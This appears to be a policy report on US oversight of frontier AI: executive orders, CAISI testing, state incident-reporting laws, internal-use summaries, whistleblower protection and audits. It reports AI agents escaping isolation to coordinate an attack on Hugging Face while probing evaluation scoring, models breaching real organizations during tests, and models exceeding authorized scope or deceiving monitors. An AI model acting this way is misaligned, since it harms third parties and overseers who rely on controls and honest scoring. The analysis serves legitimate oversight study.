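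The Act probably covered the reports on clusters and weight security. The requirement to report red-team results was easier to challenge, especially since the Supreme Court had recently become more skeptical of using old statutes to justify major new policies. No court settled the question. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, before the Commerce Department had finalized its quarterly reporting rule.

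### Testing agreements with CAISI

Most of the government's access now comes from agreements that began under Biden. In August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release and suggest safety improvements.

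The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 but kept the arrangement. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, staff from other agencies can take part in the testing, and some of it can happen in classified facilities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

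These tests can lead to quick repairs. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. By combining the flaws with another attack, someone could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and later described them publicly.

The public sees much less of this work. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, each after the model's release. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model they tested solved 35%. CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Those developers release their models' weights, so CAISI could test the models without an agreement.

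NIST's announcements of the agreements contain no promise to publish results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out other frontier developers. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to share models that lack safeguards, but it prevents customers and state officials from knowing whether CAISI found something alarming or whether the developer acted on it.

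### Claude Mythos Preview and the case for prerelease review

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. The company's relations with the government were already poor, because the Defense Department had labeled it a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

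Within weeks, the White House was considering whether to review new models before release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that it had already been working on a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments would use. Mythos made the question more urgent and extended it to models for the general public.

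Officials disagreed about how far the order should go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, talked of releasing models only once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", Bloomberg reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Others wanted the government to see each model before release but have no power to block it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the review mandatory.

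Trump pulled a later draft on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese rivals, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

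The final version allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called this "a game changer" because developers could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He is probably right about the delay, but 30 days is enough only if officials have suitable tests ready when the model arrives. Britain's AI Security Institute took five months to build the simulated company network it later used on GPT-6.2 Astra.

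### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, and its text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models".
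2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The section also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory license or approval process. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so officials could have more than 30 days' warning of a public release.

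The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Biden's order had covered both. CAISI's agreements are broader than the review, so a developer could still let CAISI test such a model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. She also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

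Published criteria would also help with a concern raised by Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He told The Register, according to Tom's Hardware, that officials could use their say over partners against companies that had fallen out with the administration. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes this concern realistic.

### Ten days later, an order that was not voluntary

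On June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's noncitizen employees, so the company shut the models off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The government did not publish the directive, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relies on Anthropic's account, in which the directive cited national security authorities. The department withdrew the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

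The June 2 order did not prevent this. Its ban on mandatory licensing limits only what officials may do under section 3 and leaves their powers under export control law intact. Developers now have to decide whether to join a voluntary review knowing that the government can shut down a model by other means. That may encourage them to cooperate, but could also make them reluctant to show officials an alarming result. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

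### A framework that the public can't read

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and those present agreed to it.

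Most of what the public knows about the framework's terms comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as covering closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. During a review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment and log who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access.

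Open-weight models appear to be exempt. A developer can't withdraw weights once people have downloaded them, so a warning before release matters most for these models. Some of the companies that make them dislike the exemption because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Officials also reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, which makes the test results more relevant to the final product. But a company may use a model internally for months before it is ready to launch, and the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack caused its damage during testing.

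Nolan found critics on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that only tech companies knew what was in "the rulebook". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, saw the start of a "de facto licensing regime" worked out in private. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass and attackers could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the list of participating companies.

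### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, after a summer of security breaches by AI agents, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a one-page accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves".

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

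- controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the team's and the auditor's reports.

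None of these layers requires a company to tell the government or the public what a model can do. The auditor's findings go to the board, which already has a right to know about the company's models. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

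Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord states that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and is expected to demand documents and testimony. The investigation could reveal more about the companies' models than the accord will, though the agency might not publish its findings.

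On October 4, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes the report due around February 1, 2027. The group first met in late October, and on December 3 its members met the signatories to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account:

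| Step | Target date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

Hiring an auditor a month before the minimum standards are due is odd, because the auditor will at first have little to measure the company against. By early December, the companies had agreed to a timetable, but none of its dates had arrived.

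### Compulsion and agreement compared

The federal arrangements differ in whom they reach, when officials learn something, how they can check it and how long the arrangement lasts.

| | Biden's order and proposed rule | CAISI agreements | June 2026 framework | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every U.S. company above the thresholds | Five developers | Developers that opt in, with closed models above a classified threshold | Six signatories |
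| Timing | Planned training, up to six months ahead under the rule | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No reports to government |
| Verification | Written answers to officials' questions | Officials test the model | Officials test the model | An auditor hired by the company |
| Durability | Revoked after less than 15 months | Survived a change of administration, with new terms | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

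Compulsory disclosure provides better coverage than voluntary agreements. A company that has something to hide can decline to sign an agreement, and officials may not know that its model exists. The voluntary lists already have gaps. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among CAISI's five partners. Biden's order also had gaps, because it relied on computing thresholds and on a statute that reaches few foreign developers, but an American company above the threshold could not opt out.

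Under Biden's order, officials would have learned about a model before it existed, giving them months to prepare tests. The order was less useful at release, because under the quarterly rule a company that finished its red-team tests just after sending one notification might have launched the model before the next was due. CAISI's testers can examine a finished model right before launch if the developer hands it over in time. Ideally, officials would get early notice of training and later have access to the model.

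Voluntary agreements have given officials better evidence than Biden's order did. Section 4.2 of the order produced only written reports, while the agreements let CAISI run its own tests on a version of the model without safeguards. Lying to federal officials is generally a crime in either case, but a company that tests its model badly can mislead them without lying. The better evidence came from CAISI's access and had little to do with the agreements being voluntary. Congress could require developers to provide the same access.

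The CAISI agreements outlasted Biden's order, which suggests that a new administration is more likely to keep an arrangement that companies accept. But this is only one case, and the Trump administration changed the office's name, priorities and terms. Either side could presumably end such an agreement, whereas only the government could end the duty to disclose under Biden's order.

The order was fragile because a new president could revoke it. Most of the Defense Production Act, its legal basis, was also due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. A statute would be harder to undo, and the FRONTIER Act, if passed, would provide for confidential reports to the Commerce Department. State laws also survive a change of president, although Trump's December 2025 order directs federal officials to challenge some of them.

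## Confidential reports on incidents and internal use, and protection for employees

Besides requiring transparency reports, the state laws give officials some confidential ways to learn about dangerous capabilities, and the public sees very little of this information. Developers must report certain incidents, and large developers must send regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. California and Illinois also protect some employees who go to the authorities.

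### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws list the same four kinds of incident, and the FRONTIER Act adapts the list. The main difference is whether someone has to be hurt before the company must report.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
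| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Always | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

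The wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's text and the US House of Representatives' bill. Gluck says the California and New York definitions are identical. Her summary of SB 53 adds loss of property to the item on loss of control, but the statute mentions only death or bodily injury.

The injury requirement makes little sense for stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the theft itself would injure nobody, and the danger would come from how the service used them later. Under the state laws, the developer would have to report the theft only once it had led to an injury, which might happen years later and be hard to trace. New York's legislators wrote in their findings that timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", but their definition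 excludes thefts that have not yet led to an injury, which are among the clearest examples of such risks.

The item on catastrophic risk won't produce many reports either. On the most natural reading, such a risk materializes only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or damage exceeds $1 billion, and officials would almost certainly know about harm on that scale without a report.

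The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, could lead companies to report too much. It doesn't define "loss of control", and only its item on deception excludes tests. In OpenAI's test of whether models stay within their permitted targets, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond them in 48% of runs. If each of those runs counted as a loss of control, a single test could produce hundreds of reports. Penalties of up to $1 million a day would give companies good reason to report anything doubtful, and officials might miss the serious cases among the trivial ones.

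A better definition would cover any case where a model gains unauthorized access to a third party's systems, even if no one is hurt. Developers could report contained test failures as a quarterly total.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the earlier federal draft, also does not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It does not list deception, so a developer that discovered a model had been misleading its monitors would have no duty to report it unless another item applied.

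### When a report is due

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours, starting when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

New York Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and wanted to require a report only when an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In late negotiations, legislative leaders got her to accept a 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents both as improvements on California's law.

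Suppose a company finds strong evidence in its logs on March 1 that a model has deceived its monitors in a reportable way, and engineers confirm it on March 12. In New York, the report would be due by March 4. On Route Fifty's reading of California's law, it would be due by March 27. From January 2027, a company that operates in all three states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline anyway.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all four texts require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state laws allow a choice of authorities, including police and public safety agencies, while the federal bill specifies law enforcement. The bill also exempts these urgent cases from its 72-hour rule. Read literally, it would let a developer report the most dangerous incidents to the police and never tell the Commerce Department, whose staff would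 be better able to understand them.

The reports are confidential, though officials may share them with other parts of government. Legislators will mostly see anonymized totals. New York's first annual report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029, so Illinois legislators might wait two years to read about an incident from early 2027. Readers may still be able to identify the developer because there are so few large ones, especially if a year's report contains only one incident.

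### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably carried out the attack.

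METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

SB 53 was the only one of these laws in force. Assuming the models were frontier models, OpenAI had clearly lost control of them in the ordinary sense. But the attack caused no known deaths or injuries and no known damage near $1 billion, so only the item on deception could have required a report.

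The agents got around OpenAI's controls by communicating when they were supposed to be isolated. It is less clear that they used "deceptive techniques", since an unauthorized message board isn't necessarily deceptive. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking skills rather than deception. OpenAI could also argue that agents trying to learn about a scoring system did not materially increase catastrophic risk. That argument is weaker, because hundreds of agents had just coordinated an attack on a real company.

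A cautious lawyer would have filed a report, but a company could reasonably have argued that none was required. If a report was due, and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the deadline was August 4. Incident reports are confidential, so the lack of a public report doesn't show whether OpenAI filed one.

The outcome would have been much clearer under the FRONTIER Act, which would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control to the Under Secretary of Commerce by July 23. The deadline might have been earlier, because the reporting period starts when a company learns the relevant facts, even if it hasn't yet drawn the right conclusion from them. If an OpenAI engineer had seen logs on July 14 showing the agents inside Hugging Face's systems, the report would have been due on July 17.

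None of these laws required Hugging Face to report, because the duty falls on the developer whose model is involved. California accepts reports from members of the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one. But officials would have learned only that an attack had happened, since OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents.

### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The incidents dated back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

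These breaches are harder to classify because the FRONTIER Act supports two readings of what it means to lose control of a model. On the broad reading, a company loses control whenever the model acts outside the limits the company intended. On the narrower reading, it loses control only when it can't stop the model. Anthropic's breaches fit the broad reading, but the company could argue that its staff had set up the tests badly and that the models had simply worked on the targets they could reach.

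This argument wouldn't matter under the state laws, because the breaches caused no known injuries. The item on deception would apply only if the models had misled Anthropic, and a faulty test setup isn't evidence that they did.

The deadlines below assume that OpenAI discovered its incident on July 20. Anthropic's deadlines are the latest possible, since it must have known about the breaches by July 30. The New York, Illinois and federal deadlines are hypothetical.

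| Law | OpenAI: report due? | Anthropic: report due? | Recipient | Deadline for OpenAI | Latest deadline for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Arguable | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | August 4 | August 14 |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Arguable | Probably not | New office in the Department of Financial Services | July 23 | August 2 |
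| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Arguable | Probably not | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | July 23 | August 2 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | Probably | Under Secretary of Commerce | July 23 | August 2 |

None of these deadlines would have forced Anthropic to discover the April breach sooner. A developer that monitors its tests poorly will find fewer incidents to report. The laws address this only indirectly, by requiring large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify incidents.

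As with the publication rules, only large developers face state penalties for failing to report an incident.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. Its engineers may use the model to write code, run experiments or train a successor, and may give it access to systems that customers can't reach. A disclosure requirement that begins at release doesn't cover this internal use or any harm the model causes before then.

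The state laws require large developers to send officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. New York and Illinois let a company propose another reasonable schedule if the administering office agrees, whereas California lets the company set one without approval.

Under the phrase "any assessment", a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize. The state laws partly address this by requiring frameworks to cover how the developer assesses and manages risks from internal use. A company that promised regular assessments in its framework would then have to carry them out.

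The House bill requires "a summary of an assessment" at least every three months unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule. That wording suggests that the company must have made an assessment, which is an improvement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the summaries.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary would first need to know about the model, and the quarterly summary might be the only document that mentioned it.

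None of the four texts specifies what a summary must contain, so a summary need not name the model, give test scores or describe what staff use it for. A company could send a one-page summary concluding that the risk from its internal models remained low, without saying that one of them had become far better at hacking since the last summary.

Three months is also a long time to wait. If a company started using a new model on October 1, just after sending one summary, officials might not read about it until December 31. The company could have released the model by then, and officials would have already learned about it from the transparency report. Notice within a few days of a model's first extensive internal use would be more helpful, particularly if the model had crossed one of the company's capability thresholds.

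New York's law also has a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports from public records requests but cites section 1421, which covers published documents, instead of section 1422, which requires the reports to be sent. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, especially since the law separately requires officials to restrict access to the reports, but a journalist who requested one could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it.

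#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Reuters reported this on September 28, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

No law would have required a transparency report on this model, because OpenAI never deployed it. The state laws would probably not have required an incident report either. Poor behavior in a test doesn't injure anyone, and even under the FRONTIER Act, exceeding a limit inside a contained test may not count as a loss of control.

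That leaves the internal-use summary. OpenAI had to send one to California if its engineers used GPT-6.1 Astra for real work and the company assessed the catastrophic risk. If OpenAI only tested the model and then shelved it, the company could argue that testing isn't "internal use", a term the laws don't define. Officials might then never have heard of a model too unreliable to sell, unless OpenAI told them voluntarily or let CAISI test it.

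Officials have reason to want to know why OpenAI, a leading developer, abandoned a nearly finished model. Other companies may be about to encounter the same problem, and the weights still exist and could be stolen. The case against requiring a report is that OpenAI found a problem and didn't release the product, which is what a safety process should achieve, and that a heavy reporting burden might discourage thorough testing. A short confidential notice whenever a company cancels a release for safety reasons would add little burden.

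### How much AI research AI systems do

Internal use matters most when developers use models for AI research. If models do more of the work of building their successors, capabilities could improve faster than outsiders expect, with fewer people checking each step. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

No state law requires a company to disclose how far it has automated its research. A report would cover this automation only if the company assessed it as a source of catastrophic risk.

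According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Rep. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and expand incident reporting. She might advance it without Rep. Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has separately called for mandatory incident reporting.

How useful such a disclosure would be depends heavily on what companies had to measure. The laboratories have already published several possible measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) covers the code Claude writes for the company, and a September post covers the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can complete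 well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported how often OpenAI's agents still needed help. METR, an outside organization, has estimated the overall acceleration inside Anthropic.

| Measure | Published result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts code rather than research progress |
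| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
| Successful 4–8 hour agent tasks at OpenAI that needed human intervention | More than half | Leaves out failed tasks |
| Overall acceleration of Anthropic's research | About 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3 | Very uncertain |

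A high share of code can go with a modest acceleration. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall acceleration is:

acceleration = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Suppose that writing code takes 40% of a research project and AI makes it five times faster. The whole project goes only about 1.5 times faster, because researchers still spend just as long choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If the law required developers to report only the share of code that AI writes, officials might greatly overestimate the speedup. They might also miss when AI systems started to do the remaining 60% of the work.

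The acceleration estimate is therefore the most important of these figures, but also the hardest to check. The share of work that Claude leads is a useful complement because it shows how much human direction remains. That share has risen so quickly that annual disclosure would be too slow. A report for the year to February would have put it below 1%, and by the next report it could have been far above 26%.

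Companies can reasonably object that a rival could learn from these figures how productive a laboratory's internal tools are. Confidential reporting would largely address this concern. They can also object that if a certain percentage triggered new duties, a company that does its own ratings would be tempted to rate its models' contribution lower. This is a reason to have outsiders check the ratings and to avoid tying duties to a single number.

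Anthropic and OpenAI have published these figures voluntarily, so officials might at first learn little new about either company from a mandatory report. Such a report would matter more for companies that publish nothing, and for any company that stopped publishing when its figures became alarming.

### Protection for employees

Every reporting duty described so far relies on the company to recognize a problem and admit it. Employees can tell officials when the company doesn't, but they may lose their jobs for doing so.

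According to Gluck, California prohibits a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General or another authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the claim but doesn't have to be right. A company also may not use a contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to prevent such a report.

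The law requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates for anyone who uses it, and notices that tell covered employees about their rights. In a dispute over retaliation, the developer bears the burden of proof, and courts must consider whether its conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. The Attorney General must report to the Legislature on employees' disclosures.

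Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee and has similar rules on notices and internal channels, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also describes an amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act that bans retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations of the new law. This amendment may help employees outside the narrow definition. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the internal reporting rules among the law's distinctive features.

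| Measure | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the law |
| New York RAISE Act | No whistleblower provision | — |
| Illinois SB 315 | Employees with the same responsibilities; possibly others through the Whistleblower Act | Violations of the law, among other things |
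| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (draft) | Employees of AI companies | Violations of federal AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act | No whistleblower provision | — |

The biggest limitation of the protections in California and Illinois is that they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of an incident response team is covered, but an engineer who prepares training data probably isn't, even if both report that a model has been misleading its monitors. A contractor who runs tests for the company is probably excluded too, because the definition refers to employees.

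The weak incident definitions reduce the protection further. Suppose a covered employee at OpenAI learned in July 2026 that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face and that the company had not told California. Telling the Attorney General about the missing report would count as disclosing a violation only if the employee had reasonable cause to think a report was due, which was uncertain. The employee could instead describe the attack as evidence of a catastrophic danger, but that standard is hard to meet for an incident in which nobody was hurt.

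These provisions protect only reports to the authorities and within the company, so they do not cover someone who goes straight to a journalist. That limit is reasonable for details that could help someone build a weapon, but it is harder to defend when an employee wants to tell the public that a system card left out an embarrassing test.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower protections. It already bars employers from retaliating against workers who tell a public body about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It applies to workers generally, without California's restriction to certain jobs. But the RAISE Act doesn't require AI companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel or tell employees about these rights.

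At the federal level, the discussion draft from June 2026 would protect employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI laws. It would cover more people than California's law, but it would not protect someone who reported a serious danger that broke no federal rule. It also would not require the notices and internal reporting channels that California and Illinois require. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by covering contractors, former employees and some dangers that break no law.

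The FRONTIER Act has no such protection. It would let any member of the public, including a developer's employees, send the Under Secretary a confidential incident report. Officials would have to restrict access to the report, but the bill wouldn't stop a company from firing an employee it identified as the source. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but not those from the public, so an employee's warning that a company had concealed an incident could go unread.

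## Outside audits of developers' claims

Readers of a developer's reports, and most officials who receive them, have to rely on the company's own account of what it did and found. An outsider with access to the company's records, staff or models can check that account, but the value of the check depends on what the outsider examines.

### Testing, compliance and adequacy

METR and CAISI test the model, while a compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework. In an adequacy assessment, outsiders judge whether following the framework perfectly would keep the risk acceptably low.

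Suppose a company's framework has one threshold for biological weapons, which a model reaches when it can replace a team of experts. In the framework, the company promises that two outside biologists will spend a day with each new model and that a committee will read their findings before release. The company hires the biologists, they conclude that the model can't replace a team of experts, and the committee approves the release.

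| Check | Question | Result for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | What can the model do? | Testers who spend six weeks on it find that it gives amateurs substantial help with a known pathogen |
| Compliance audit | Did the company follow its framework? | Pass, because the biologists and the committee did what the framework promised |
| Adequacy assessment | Is the framework good enough? | Fail, because it has no threshold for helping amateurs and a day is too short to bring out the model's abilities |

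A company with excellent safeguards could also fail a compliance audit because it skipped a review it had promised in its framework. Compliance audits therefore give companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

### Why two states dropped audits and Illinois required them

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from 2026. In the summer of 2025, SB 53 had a milder requirement, with audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed it that September, shortly before passing the bill. New York's legislators also dropped an annual audit from the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025. Legislators most likely dropped the audits because technology companies opposed them as too burdensome. Senator Wiener, the author of SB 53, also needed the signature of the governor who had vetoed his SB 1047.

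Illinois then put the outside audit requirement into SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The industry's position had softened by then. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI had endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. The endorsement made the bill as a whole harder to portray as hostile to the industry, though it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the audit. Legislators also gave companies plenty of time to prepare.

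From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Its report must cover:

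- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the framework;
- the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed;
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest.

The audit covers the framework and also the rules on transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and false statements, which are in the same section of the law. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed its framework but published a misleading summary of a test. The rules on incident reports are in a different section, so the auditor is not required to check whether the company reported a dangerous incident.

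The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until 2029. A company that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that fails to publish its framework.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. That is true of procedures, but the law doesn't require the auditor to test a model, so the company in the example above could pass its audit every year while its models became more useful to amateurs.

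### The FRONTIER Act's audits and licensed assessors

The House text of the federal bill would require both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment, though only the largest companies would need the assessment. Much of the compliance audit's wording comes from the same template as Illinois's. The assessment would come from an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

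| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an outsider | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| What the outsider checks | Compliance with the framework and several publication rules | Compliance with the framework | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, as well as compliance |
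| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| What the outsider can see | Necessary materials, unredacted | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Necessary materials, staff and systems |
| When it starts | January 1, 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a license |

Access to staff and systems improves on Illinois's law, which mentions only materials. An auditor who can question engineers may learn about a test that never appeared in the company's records.

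#### What counts as adequate

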